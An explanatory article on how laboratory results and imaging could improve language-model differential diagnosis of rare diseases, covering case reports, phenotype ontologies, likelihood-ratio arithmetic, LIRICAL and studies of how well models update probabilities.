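# Laboratory tests and imaging in language-model differential diagnosis of rare diseases

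## Differential diagnosis, rare diseases and the data involved

A differential diagnosis is the ranked list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings. A clinician starts the list from the history and physical examination, orders tests, and removes or reorders candidates as results come back. This is hard for rare diseases because there are thousands of them, most doctors never see most of them, and their early symptoms often look like those of common illnesses. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage, can name many rare diseases from a description of symptoms, and researchers now ask them for candidate lists. The obvious next step is to give the models the laboratory results and scans that a clinician would also want to see.

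### A boy with darkening skin

*Easily misdiagnosed X-linked adrenoleukodystrophy*, a case report, describes a boy whose skin and mucous membranes began to darken when he was four. This sign has many possible causes, including some medicines, excess iron, several hormone disorders and a number of inherited syndromes.

His doctors measured two hormones at 8 in the morning. ACTH, the pituitary hormone that drives the adrenal glands to make cortisol, was above 1,250 pg/ml, against a reference range of 7.2 to 63.4. Cortisol was at the low end of its reference range. High ACTH with low-normal cortisol points to failing adrenal glands, which rules out most of the list. The doctors diagnosed this failure, called Addison's disease, and prescribed hydrocortisone. His ACTH was normal within two months and stayed normal for more than two years, and the darkening eased.

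By then the list of possible diagnoses was short and did not include the right disease. "Addison's disease" means that the adrenal glands have failed, but the term does not specify why. At seven the boy caught influenza and ran a high fever for three days, and within days his thinking became odd and his attention poor. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of his brain showed abnormal signal around the splenium, the rear end of the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Autoimmune damage to the adrenal glands, a common cause of Addison's disease, would not explain the MRI finding. A gene test then found a variant in *ABCD1*, and the diagnosis became X-linked adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that attacks both the adrenal glands and the insulation of nerve fibres.

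The boy's darkened skin is a phenotype, an observable abnormality. The examination, the hormone values, the MRI and the gene sequence each belong to a different modality, or kind of clinical data. The gene test is a confirmatory test, one whose result nearly establishes the diagnosis, whereas the MRI only made some candidates much likelier than others. Blood chemistry can also come close to confirming this disease. *Primary adrenal insufficiency resulting in diagnosis of rare ABCD1 pathogenic variant* (Jin, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old man with unexplained adrenal failure whose blood had high levels of certain very long chain fatty acids, and whose gene test then confirmed the diagnosis. The same blood test might well have spared the boy three years with the wrong diagnosis.

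Test results can also be misleading. The patient in *X-linked Adrenoleukodystrophy in a 20-Year-Old Male With an ABCD1 Gene Mutation* had dark skin, fatigue, weight loss and thirst at 13, with very high ACTH and low cortisol. His doctors ordered a brain MRI, which was normal, and his diagnosis remained Addison's disease until he came back at 20 with blurred vision, headaches and poor concentration. A system that treated the normal scan as strong evidence against adrenoleukodystrophy would have ranked the correct diagnosis lower.

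### Codes for findings and diseases

Software needs these findings in a standard form, usually as terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* (Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the HPO comes with lists of typical phenotypes for more than 8,100 rare diseases and that almost all diagnostic software in clinical genetics uses it. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* reports that it had over 13,000 terms in April 2023, joined by "is-a" links that let a program treat a specific abnormality as a case of a more general one. Many laboratory findings also have HPO terms, but the terms leave out the measured value, so an ACTH of 70 and an ACTH of 1,250 are both coded as "raised ACTH".

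Orphanet, a European reference database, gives each rare disease a permanent number, the ORPHAcode, and records how often each phenotype accompanies it, using bands such as "very frequent" (80 to 99% of patients). In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used those records to count the rare diseases associated with each phenotype, and the counts ranged from 1 to 1,026. They concluded that symptoms alone leave too many candidates and proposed adding laboratory tests and imaging, though their experiment gave the models only phenotypes.

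### How many diseases, how many patients, how long a wait

Legal definitions of a rare disease differ. The European Union's limit is 1 person in 2,000 and Japan's is 1 in 2,500, while the United States counts any disease with fewer than 200,000 patients in the country. The US limit equalled 86 per 100,000 people when Congress set it in 1983, and it has become stricter because the population has grown.

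The number of rare diseases depends on what counts as a single disease. Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues (2026), in *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*, give 6,527 as of July 2025. Orphanet also lists 1,084 subtypes and 2,173 groups of diseases, for a total of 9,784 entries. Totals above 10,000 usually come from merging Orphanet with a genetic catalogue that often splits one clinical disease into several entries by gene. The American database in *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, which lists more than 10,000, draws on both. The choice of count determines what is a correct answer for a diagnostic system, including whether a model must name the subtype as well as the disease.

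Estimates of how many people have a rare disease run from 3.5% to 10%. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) added up the prevalence of 3,585 diseases and reached 3.5 to 5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people. The true share is probably higher, because the total leaves out rare cancers, infections and poisonings, which epidemiologists count by new cases per year, and about a third of the remaining diseases had no usable figure. The often-quoted 6 to 8% is less well supported. The same team traced it to American publications of around 1990 that gave no supporting analysis. *Rare versus common diseases* reaches 6.38% by summing every measured prevalence on Orphanet's website, but that sum mixes people living with a disease and babies born with one. Lucano and colleagues cite a newer range of 329 to 624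 million people, roughly 4 to 7.5% of the world. The "1 in 10 Americans" in *MIMIC-RD* comes from a university news item. The best single estimate to use is 3.5 to 5.9%, treated as a minimum.

About 85% of rare diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, yet Nguengang Wakap and colleagues found that the 149 most common ones account for nearly 80% of patients, and the 390 most common for more than 98%. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* reports a similar pattern, which is expected because it starts from the same database. A model tested on ordinary hospital patients can therefore score well by correctly diagnosing only a few hundred diseases, and its score will be a poor measure of how it performs on the other six thousand.

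Diagnosis of a rare disease often takes years, but the time varies widely. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 people in Europe who had a confirmed rare disease, or their relatives. The mean time from first symptom to diagnosis was 4.7 years, but the median was only nine months, and a quarter waited more than five years. Nearly all of the delay came after the first visit to a doctor. At least one misdiagnosis was reported by 73%, which here includes doctors dismissing the symptoms or calling them psychological. The survey recruited largely through patient organisations and social media and could not include anyone still without a diagnosis, so its figures may be too high or too low. In the Italian region of Campania, *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* found a mean delay of 3.4 years among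 7,909 patients, with 46% waiting more than a year.

### What a language model does when asked for a list

A language model generates a list of diagnoses one token at a time, rather than looking the patient up in a table of diseases. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many current models write out long reasoning before the list. The top-ranked disease is the one the model writes first in the list, which usually reflects how strongly the description suggests it. However, the model does not have to compare all 6,527 candidates at any step, and a disease it leaves out of the list has no rank.

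Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, published the prompt they used for 90 patients of an American programme for people whom other doctors had failed to diagnose. The patients' median time from first symptom to the end of their evaluation was 7.6 years. The prompt instructs the model to list specific genetic diseases from most to least likely, with reasons and a next test for each, and then to list non-genetic diseases separately. Because there are two lists, no candidate is first overall, which makes scoring awkward. GPT-4o included the exact final diagnosis in 13.3% of cases and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 10.0%, compared with 5.6% for the programme's own earlier clinical review. Both models are now well behind the best available.

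In their sample answer, the model put frontotemporal dementia first, partly because of "frontal and temporal atrophy" on imaging. It had received a written description of this finding in a clinical summary, not the scan itself. A text-only model can use a scan only through such a description. A model that accepts images has an additional component that cuts the picture into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers, which the model processes alongside the text tokens. It can in principle pick up something the radiologist left out, but it can also misread the picture.

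### What the data look like

The boy's first hormone results, as a record, would look like this:

| Test | Value | Unit | Reference range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTH | above 1,250 | pg/ml | 7.2–63.4 | 8 am |
| Cortisol | 238.5 | nmol/L | 198.7–797.5 | 8 am |

Every column is needed to interpret a result. "Above 1,250" is a lower bound rather than an exact value, and probably marks the most that the laboratory's method could measure. The unit matters because hospitals report the same test in different units. The patient from Karachi had a cortisol of 4 μg/dl. The boy's figure is sixty times as large, but once both are in the same unit, his cortisol is only about twice as high. Published records also contain mistakes. *A case of adrenomyeloneuropathy caused by a novel point mutation*, on another form of the same disease, prints ACTH in μg/dL, which makes the concentration ten thousand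 times what it would be in pg/ml. The reference range beside it, 12 to 46, makes sense only in pg/ml, so the unit is almost certainly a misprint. A reader who knows the test will notice the error, but a program that converts units automatically will miss it unless someone has built in a check.

The reference range shows the values the laboratory considers normal for its method. The time matters because both hormones normally peak in the morning and fall during the day. The date matters even more, because the boy's ACTH was normal two months into treatment, and a model given only that value, without the prescription, could reasonably have dropped adrenal disease from the list.

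A computer receives a scan as a grid of pixels, each a number giving the brightness of one small spot. A brain MRI is a stack of these grids, one for each slice, repeated under several machine settings that bring out different properties of the tissue. The pixels have no anatomical labels, so the radiologist identifies structures such as the splenium in a written report. The boy's case report records high signal near the splenium and behind the adjacent fluid-filled ventricles. Someone had already found the abnormality and worked out where it was, which is the hard part of reading the scan. Reports may also name the disease the radiologist suspects. When a model is being tested, this is a form of leakage, meaning that the input gives away the answer.

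### Measuring a test and measuring a list

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a test separates people who have a disease from people who don't. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. If 20 people have it and 18 of them test positive, sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. If 200 people don't have it and 190 of them test negative, specificity is 95%. Together they determine the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a test result should change the odds that a patient has the disease.

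A model that sorts patients into "possibly rare" and "probably not" is a test in this sense. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 77.8% and a specificity of 93.5% for a model that screens patients on history and examination alone. It would miss 222 of every 1,000 patients with a rare disease and wrongly flag 65 of every 1,000 without one.

Top-k accuracy, which some papers call Hit@k or Recall@k, is the share of cases in which the correct disease is among the first k candidates in a ranked list. Suppose a model lists ten candidates for each of ten patients. The correct disease comes first for three patients, between second and fifth for four, and eighth for one, and is missing for two. Top-1 accuracy is then 30%, top-5 accuracy 70% and top-10 accuracy 80%. The best model that Eiz AlDin and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B, had a top-1 accuracy of 20.3% and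 a top-10 accuracy of 40.1% on phenotypes drawn from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records.

*RareLens* reports a system's diagnostic accuracy on 8,567 cases before and after follow-up results were added. With the information available at a first visit, top-1 accuracy was 65.5% and top-5 accuracy was 79.6%. Adding the laboratory and imaging findings from the follow-up visit raised these to 88.4% and 96.1%. GPT-5 alone improved by a similar amount, from 57.1% to 81.0% at top-1. These are large gains, but the follow-up tests were meant to confirm the diagnosis, and some of the results may have made it nearly obvious. The accuracy figures also show only the net change. If the new results brought the correct disease into the top five for 20 of every 100 patients and pushed it out for 3, top-5 accuracy would still rise by 17 points, although those 3 patients would be worse off than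 before the tests.

Anyone who builds or has to approve such a system therefore needs to know whether adding laboratory results and scans shortens the list of possible diagnoses without removing the correct one. They also need to know what developers must show before clinicians rely on the system.

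## Why test results can shorten the list of candidates

### The proposal in *MIMIC-RD*

Eiz AlDin and colleagues proposed laboratory tests and scans as a remedy for the poor results of their experiment. They sampled 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV and searched the clinical notes with a language-model pipeline, which picks out phrases that may name a rare disease, checks each one and matches it to an Orphanet code. It found such phrases in the notes of 223 patients. Four medical students read each mention in context and judged whether the patient had the disease, and the team kept the mentions on which at least three students agreed. That left 145 patients with 192 diagnoses, covering 120 diseases.

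The same pipeline turned the patients' discharge summaries into HPO terms, about 128 per patient. The team gave each patient's terms to five open models and asked each model to rank the ten most likely rare diseases.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 35.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 18.2% | 30.2% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 13.0% | 27.6% | 33.3% |
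| OpenBioLLM 70B | 9.5% | 17.9% | 26.3% |
| Mixtral 70B | 6.8% | 15.8% | 22.6% |

Llama 3.3, the best of the five models, placed 77 of the 192 diseases in its top ten, 39 of them first. OpenBioLLM, a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training, did much worse. All five are small open models, far behind the best available in late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a current system would do.

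The team argues for adding laboratory results and X-rays because a single phenotype can fit up to 1,026 rare diseases, but it didn't test whether adding them helps. That figure is for the least specific phenotype alone. Far fewer diseases fit several phenotypes at once, and the models had about 128 phenotypes for each patient. They still missed most of the diseases, so a shortage of findings can't be the whole explanation.

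Eiz AlDin and colleagues concluded that the models had the relevant information but ranked other diseases higher, because patients typically had at least one phenotype that Orphanet lists for their disease, whether or not the model named it. If they are right, more data may not help much, because a model that ranks diseases badly from 128 findings could do just as badly with 160. But their evidence is weak, since anyone with 128 recorded phenotypes will share at least one with a great many diseases. The study's own comparison is also evidence against this conclusion. Patients whose disease a model found shared many phenotypes with that disease's Orphanet profile, while patients whose disease it missed shared fewer. Some of the latter may well have lacked the findings that would identify their disease, and a test could supply those.

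Some of the 128 phenotypes were probably test findings already. Discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, usually cover the main laboratory results and scans. A term such as "cerebellar atrophy" can only come from a scan. In many cases the doctors also knew the diagnosis by then, which may have influenced the findings they wrote down. The team removed phenotypes that were themselves rare diseases, but not phenotypes that came from tests. *MIMIC-RD* therefore does not provide a symptoms-only baseline, and a later experiment that added test results to the same lists could be giving the models some findings twice.

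### How a result changes the odds

The effect of a test result on the probability of a disease depends on two numbers. The pre-test probability is how likely the disease was before the result, and the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is if the patient has the disease than if not. The rule that joins them follows from Bayes' theorem. Write D for the disease and x for the result:

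P(D given x) = P(x given D) × P(D) / P(x)

P(not D given x) = P(x given not D) × P(not D) / P(x)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(x), which is usually the hardest term to estimate. A probability divided by its complement is called the odds, so what remains is:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

For a test with two outcomes, the likelihood ratio for a positive result is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and for a negative result it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a clinical review, notes that these ratios are largely independent of how common the disease is. A ratio measured in one hospital can therefore often be used in another, as long as each hospital uses its own pre-test probability.

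A test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, for a positive result. If the pre-test probability of a disease is 2%, the odds are 2 to 98. A positive result multiplies them by 19, to 38 to 98, which is a probability of about 28%. If the pre-test probability is 1 in 10,000, the same result raises it only to about 0.2%, because most positive results are false. At this rate, 100 of a million people have the disease and 95 of them test positive, but so do 49,995 of the 999,900 who don't have it.

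A rare disease can remain improbable even after a positive result on an accurate test. People often overlook this, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives an example from breast screening in a group where 1% have cancer. If the mammogram has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer.

Several positive results together can make an initially unlikely disease probable. If the starting probability is 1 in 10,000 and each result has a likelihood ratio of 19, two positive results raise the probability to 3.5%, three to 41% and four to 93%, provided that the results are independent. A single confirmatory test does the same because its likelihood ratio is in the thousands.

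In practice, few patients start with a disease probability as low as 1 in 10,000. By the time a doctor orders a specialised test, the patient's symptoms have raised the probability of some diseases well above their prevalence in the population. A system that used population prevalence for someone already in an endocrinology clinic would underestimate the probability of rare endocrine diseases.

### Several candidates at once

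A differential diagnosis includes many diseases that could explain the same findings. After a test result, each candidate's new probability is its current probability times the probability of the result under that disease, rescaled so that all the candidates' probabilities add up to 100%. A result changes the order of the candidates only if it is more probable under some of them than others.

This explains what happened to the boy with darkening skin. His hormone results did little to separate autoimmune damage from adrenoleukodystrophy because both diseases produce the same pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that after the hormone tests the probability was 90% for autoimmune damage and 10% for adrenoleukodystrophy, and that an MRI at that stage would be abnormal in 1% of boys with autoimmune damage and 40% of boys with adrenoleukodystrophy. If the scan is abnormal, multiplying each disease's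 probability by its rate of abnormal scans gives 0.009 for autoimmune damage and 0.04 for adrenoleukodystrophy, which raises the probability of adrenoleukodystrophy to 82%. If the scan is normal, the same calculation with the rates of normal scans gives 0.891 and 0.06, and the probability of adrenoleukodystrophy falls only from 10% to 6%.

A test can therefore be strong evidence when its result is abnormal but weak evidence when it is normal, as with the patient whose brain MRI was normal at 13.

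### How LIRICAL applies likelihood ratios to phenotypes

*Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm* (Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues, 2020) introduces LIRICAL, a program that uses this arithmetic to rank genetic diseases without a language model. LIRICAL treats each HPO term as a test result.

The numerator of the ratio is the share of people with the disease who have the phenotype, taken from published case series in the HPO database. For example, 19 of 437 patients with neurofibromatosis type 1 (about 4%) had seizures. Where nobody has recorded a frequency, LIRICAL assumes 100%.

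The denominator of the likelihood ratio is how common the phenotype is among people without the disease. Nobody has measured this for 13,000 phenotypes in the general population, so LIRICAL assumes that every patient has some genetic disease and averages the phenotype's frequency over all the other diseases in its database. If 13 of the other 7,622 diseases always cause the phenotype and the rest never do, the average is 13 / 7,622, and a disease that also always causes it gets a ratio of nearly 600. If 1,026 of them always cause it, the ratio is only about 7. A phenotype's usefulness to a doctor is thus roughly inversely proportional to the number of diseases that fit it, and *MIMIC-RD*'s range of 1 to 1,026 diseases corresponds to a very wide range of likelihood ratios.

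Patients' terms often fail to match a disease's terms exactly, so LIRICAL uses the HPO's "is-a" links:

- If the patient's term is more general than the disease's, such as "cataract" for "polar cataract", the program uses the frequency of the specific term.
- If the patient's term is one step more specific, the program divides the frequency by the number of terms at that level. A disease that causes fainting in 72% of patients gets 24% for one of three kinds of fainting.
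- If the two terms are only distantly related, the ratio is usually low, but never below 1/100. A term unrelated to anything in the disease's profile gets exactly 1/100.
- If the database states that the disease does not cause the phenotype, the ratio is 1/1,000.

LIRICAL multiplies the ratios for all the terms, includes a ratio for the patient's genetic variants when available, and combines the product with the pre-test probability. Adding genetic data greatly improved its results on 384 published cases. It put the correct disease in the top three 43.7% of the time from phenotypes alone, and the correct gene in the top three 92.9% of the time with genetic data as well. The figures are not quite comparable because one counts diseases and the other genes, and because the researchers had inserted the known harmful variant into an otherwise normal genetic file.

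Normal findings can matter as much as abnormal ones. Marfan syndrome and Loeys-Dietz syndrome share many features, but a displaced lens in the eye is typical only of Marfan. In ten of the cases, the patient's record listed an absent feature that favoured one candidate over another. LIRICAL ranked the correct disease first in all ten, with a mean post-test probability of 98.9%. Leaving out the absent feature lowered the mean to 72.6%. However, most absent features have little effect, because the database seldom records what a disease does not cause. The LIRICAL documentation reports only 921 such entries in the 2019 release, and gives a likelihood ratio of 1.008 for a typical absent feature that the disease's profile doesn't mention. A system that relied on the same database would get little from a normal laboratory result.

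LIRICAL's post-test probabilities can add up to more than 100%, because the program compares each disease separately with "some other genetic disease" and never rescales the probabilities. In an example with a variant in the gene *FBN1*, it gives Marfan syndrome 100% and a related disease, Marfan lipodystrophy syndrome, 99%. A doctor can use the figures to rank candidates and to see when even the top one is a poor match, but not to work out how one patient's risk is divided among the diseases.

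The program also gives every disease the same pre-test probability. Robinson and colleagues defend this for patients who reach genetic sequencing, since doctors may recognise the more common genetic diseases without sequencing. It would work poorly in an ordinary hospital, because some rare diseases are far more common than others. A disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people has pre-test odds about a hundred times higher than one that affects 1 in a million, and a single result with a likelihood ratio of 19 is not enough to make up that difference.

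*Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* (Beckwith, Danis and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the doctor raise the starting probability of a whole group of diseases. With 8,297 diseases, each starts at 0.012%, and a setting of 5 raises every disease in the suspected group about sixfold, to 0.072%. In tests on 787 published cases, the correct disease moved up the list on average, but this was almost bound to happen because the boosted group always contained it. The team acknowledges that a wrong hunch would push the correct disease down, but did not measure how often doctors' hunches are wrong.

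### When the ratio itself is uncertain

Frequencies for rare diseases often come from very few patients. The HPO entry for Meckel syndrome type 7 records a heart defect, patent ductus arteriosus, in two of seven patients. A 95% confidence interval for that frequency runs from about 4% to 71%. If 10% of patients with other diseases have the defect, its likelihood ratio could range from 0.4 to 7, so finding it might count mildly against the syndrome or strongly for it. The defect's absence is also ambiguous, with a ratio between 0.3 and 1.1.

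*Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) uses the term "dilation" for cases where a doctor starts with one pre-test probability and ends, whatever the test result, with a range of post-test probabilities that includes the starting figure. This can happen when some plausible values for the test's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100% and others to less, since a test whose values add up to exactly 100% gives no information. Whether a test has this problem does not depend on the pre-test probability. System builders should therefore let a result with a poorly measured likelihood ratio move a candidate very little, however striking the result looks.

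### Lowering a candidate or deleting it

A program can use a test result to reweight the candidates, multiplying each one's odds by a ratio and keeping them all, or to delete those that don't fit. Deletion shortens the list much faster. If two filters applied in turn each keep a tenth of the candidates, a list of 1,026 diseases shrinks to about 103 and then to about 10, which a doctor can read in a minute.

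But if each filter keeps the correct disease 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both filters will keep it in only 81% of cases, and five such filters would keep it in 59%. The doctor would see a short, plausible list every time and couldn't tell from it whether the correct disease had been removed.

Reweighting candidates can lead to the same mistakes as deleting them, but later evidence can correct those mistakes. If a test with 95% sensitivity and specificity is wrongly negative, the odds of the correct disease fall by a factor of 19, and one positive result from an equally good test restores them. A deleted disease has a probability of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise. Even LIRICAL's largest penalty, a ratio of 1/1,000, can be reversed. The worked example in its documentation includes matches with ratios of 153 and 6.8, which together would cancel it.

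Robinson and colleagues tested something close to this. Some genetic diseases appear only when both copies of a gene carry a harmful variant, and sequencing sometimes finds just one of the two. A strict filter would then discard the disease, whereas LIRICAL only ranks it lower. The team removed one variant from each of 221 cases of such diseases. The share of cases in which LIRICAL ranked the correct gene first fell from 84.6% to 62.0%. For Exomiser, a well-known program for the same task, it fell from 71.0% to 20.1%. The programs differ in other ways, so the filter may not account for the whole gap. They also added severe short-sightedness, an unrelated finding, to the record of a patient with a rare form of ataxia. A rule that the disease must explain every finding would have removed the right answer, but LIRICAL still ranked it first, with help from the patient's genetic data.

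Language models can rule out candidates without being asked to. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a non-medical experiment in which two older models estimated how likely doctors and nurses are to perform surgery. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the figure for nurses at exactly 0% in all 420 trials, and GPT-4o did so in nearly all of its trials. A likelihood of zero makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so no other evidence could change the conclusion. A model that gave a normal scan a 0% likelihood in patients with adrenoleukodystrophy would likewise rule out the disease whenever a scan was normal, regardless of other findings.

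Any list of ten also leaves out thousands of diseases. This does less harm if the software keeps scores for the diseases it doesn't display, so that the next test result can bring one back. A language model that writes a new list of ten each time keeps no scores for the rest, so the developer has to store earlier candidates outside the model or have the model score a fixed, longer list.

### Why overlapping results count for less

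Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the results are independent both among people who have the disease and among people who don't. Medical findings often aren't independent in this way because one cause produces several of them.

The extreme case is a laboratory that measures the same blood sample twice. The second reading adds almost no information, so the combined likelihood ratio of two positive results is still about 19. A program that multiplies the two ratios gets 361. If the pre-test probability is 2%, the correct post-test probability is about 28%, but the program calculates 88%.

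Less obvious overlaps are common. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) gives the example of two depression questionnaires. The longer one includes both questions from the shorter one, so their errors tend to coincide. The worked example in the LIRICAL documentation multiplies likelihood ratios of 45.4 for rod-cone dystrophy, 32.6 for macular degeneration and 1.27 for thinned blood vessels in the retina, which gives about 1,875. But all three findings describe the same damaged retina. If the second and third usually accompany the first, the true combined ratio is much closer to 45.

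Evidence against a disease can overlap in the same way. A program might count the boy's normal ACTH and lighter skin during treatment as two separate reasons to doubt adrenal disease, even though hydrocortisone caused both.

Filters with overlapping errors are safer but less useful. If two filters wrongly remove the correct disease in the same patients, it stays on the list in 90% of cases, compared with 81% if their errors were independent. If they also remove the same wrong diseases, the second filter removes nothing more and the list stays at 103.

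The problem grows with the number of findings. LIRICAL's test cases averaged 11 terms per patient, compared with about 128 in *MIMIC-RD*, where kidney failure alone could easily account for a dozen. *CAVaLRi* extends LIRICAL's method to large sets of phenotypes, including those extracted from notes by software. It learns from data how much weight to give the phenotype ratio relative to the ratios for the genetic variant and its inheritance in the family. This can keep a long list of phenotypes from outweighing the other evidence, but a weight on the total cannot separate repeated findings from independent ones.

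### How well language models estimate these probabilities

When a language model receives a laboratory result, any reweighting of the candidate diagnoses takes place inside the network. The model multiplies by a likelihood ratio only if it writes out the calculation. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* argues that the probability a model assigns to its next word is not a pre-test probability. One reason is that this probability depends on wording. Even when a model strongly favors one diagnosis, it may divide its probability between two names for it, such as "Addison's disease" and "primary adrenal insufficiency".

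Researchers therefore ask models for estimates and compare them with published figures. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) ran primary-care cases through o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, 100 times each. They compared its answers with earlier ones from GPT-4 and 553 clinicians. The study later appeared in *Science* (EMJ, *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*). The table gives median estimates as percentages.

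| Case | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before test | 25–42 | 70 | 72 | 80 |
| Pneumonia, after positive | 46–65 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Breast cancer, before test | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Breast cancer, after positive | 3–9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 50 |
| Cardiac ischaemia, before test | 1–4.4 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Cardiac ischaemia, after positive | 2–11 | 10.9 | 68.7 | 70 |
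| Urinary infection, before test | 0–1 | 15 | 25.6 | 20 |
| Urinary infection, after positive | 0–8.3 | 90 | 90 | 80 |

The models and the clinicians mostly overestimated the probability of disease. Converting the medians to odds shows where the errors arose. For breast cancer, the clinicians' move from 5% to 50% implies a likelihood ratio of 19, which is reasonable because the reference figures imply roughly 15 to 33. However, their starting probability was about twenty times too high. For urinary infection, o1-preview started too high and also raised its estimate too much after the test result. Its likelihood ratio was about 51, compared with about 9 from the upper ends of the reference ranges. These two errors need different remedies, and recording only the final probability would hide the difference between them.

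These are common conditions with well-studied tests. Brodeur and colleagues did not ask about rare diseases, for which the correct probabilities are much lower and the published likelihood ratios are of much poorer quality.

Newer models can reproduce the rules but do not reliably apply them. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a scoring rule for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The rule adds points for findings such as a fast heart rate or recent surgery, and the total gives a low, intermediate or high pre-test probability. When the researchers listed the findings without naming the rule, the model gave each its exact published weight in all 20 runs. They then had it classify all 384 possible patients, again without naming the rule. It agreed with the rule in 62.6% of cases when the prompt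 listed only the findings that were present, and in 41.7% when the prompt also listed absent ones.

The effect of the absent findings matters most when adding laboratory results, because most results in a typical panel are normal. The model classified 24% of the rule's high-risk patients as low-risk when the prompt spelled out the absent findings, but only 1.4% when a shorter prompt gave the same information by stating that anything unlisted was absent. In 2 to 3% of comparisons, adding a risk factor lowered the model's answer, which could not happen if the model were adding up positive weights. The model usually replied with a single word, as the prompt asked, and might have done better if it had always written out the sum. The study measures agreement with a rule, not with patients' actual diagnoses, but a model whose answer changes when a normal result is reworded is hard to trust with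 a panel of fifty normal results.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how models' estimates change as results arrive, using the risk that each of 2,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When they altered the breathing measurements, the estimates from their main model, Qwen3-8B, usually moved in the right direction, and moved further for larger changes. But strongly worsening measurements raised the estimate by 45 points on average, while equally strong improvement lowered it by 26. Part of the difference arose because low estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but an imbalance remained after the researchers allowed for that. If the same pattern holds in diagnosis, abnormal results will move diseases up the list more than normal results move them down, and lists will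 stay too long.

The researchers also told the model that its previous estimate had been 10% or 90% while leaving the patient's data unchanged, and its new estimate moved by 26 points. This shift is a problem because the starting figure was arbitrary. If both figures had been sound, the higher pre-test probability should have raised the estimate, and Bayes' rule would usually require a much larger gap. Giving Qwen3-8B its own earlier estimate made the next one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. All eight models in the study were small, and Qwen3-8B predicted ventilation barely better than chance to begin with.

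Good evidence concentrates a model's probabilities on the right disease. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), nine models chose among ten candidates, and the researchers examined cases in which a model had answered too early. Once they supplied enough evidence to settle the case, the probability of the correct diagnosis rose by 25 to 33 points on average. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) also measured entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many candidates and low when it is concentrated on a few. After the first three pieces of evidence, chosen with knowledge of what had mattered, the probability of the correct diagnosis rose by 30 points and entropy fell by 0.44 bits, equivalent to removing about a quarter of a set of equally likely candidates. When the model chose its own evidence, the probability of the correct diagnosis rose more slowly and entropy did not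 clearly fall.

A model can reach the correct diagnosis from complete evidence even if it handles the list of candidates poorly along the way. Medical Economics reports that the 21 models in one study reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the information, but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would score the intermediate steps. Its top mark for updating goes to a model that starts from a plausible prior, revises its estimates in proportion to the evidence and does not count related findings twice. The rubric gives no mark for updating when a case presents everything at once, as *MIMIC-RD* does, because no revision is visible.

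Some developers have moved the probability calculations out of the language model. *MedClarify* (2026) does so because a model's confidence scores may not change consistently with new evidence added to the text of a case. After each new answer from the patient, its software multiplies each disease's probability by the likelihood of that answer given the disease, then smooths the result to avoid extreme values. *MoBayes* (2026) goes further and leaves the diagnosis to a separate Bayesian program. Its accuracy was nearly the same for common and rare diseases, while GPT-5.4 alone was much less accurate on the rare ones, partly because its training text mentions them less. But "rare" there means the 16 least common of 49 diseases, and the synthetic patients were generated from tables of symptoms and diseases, which suits a program that uses such tables.

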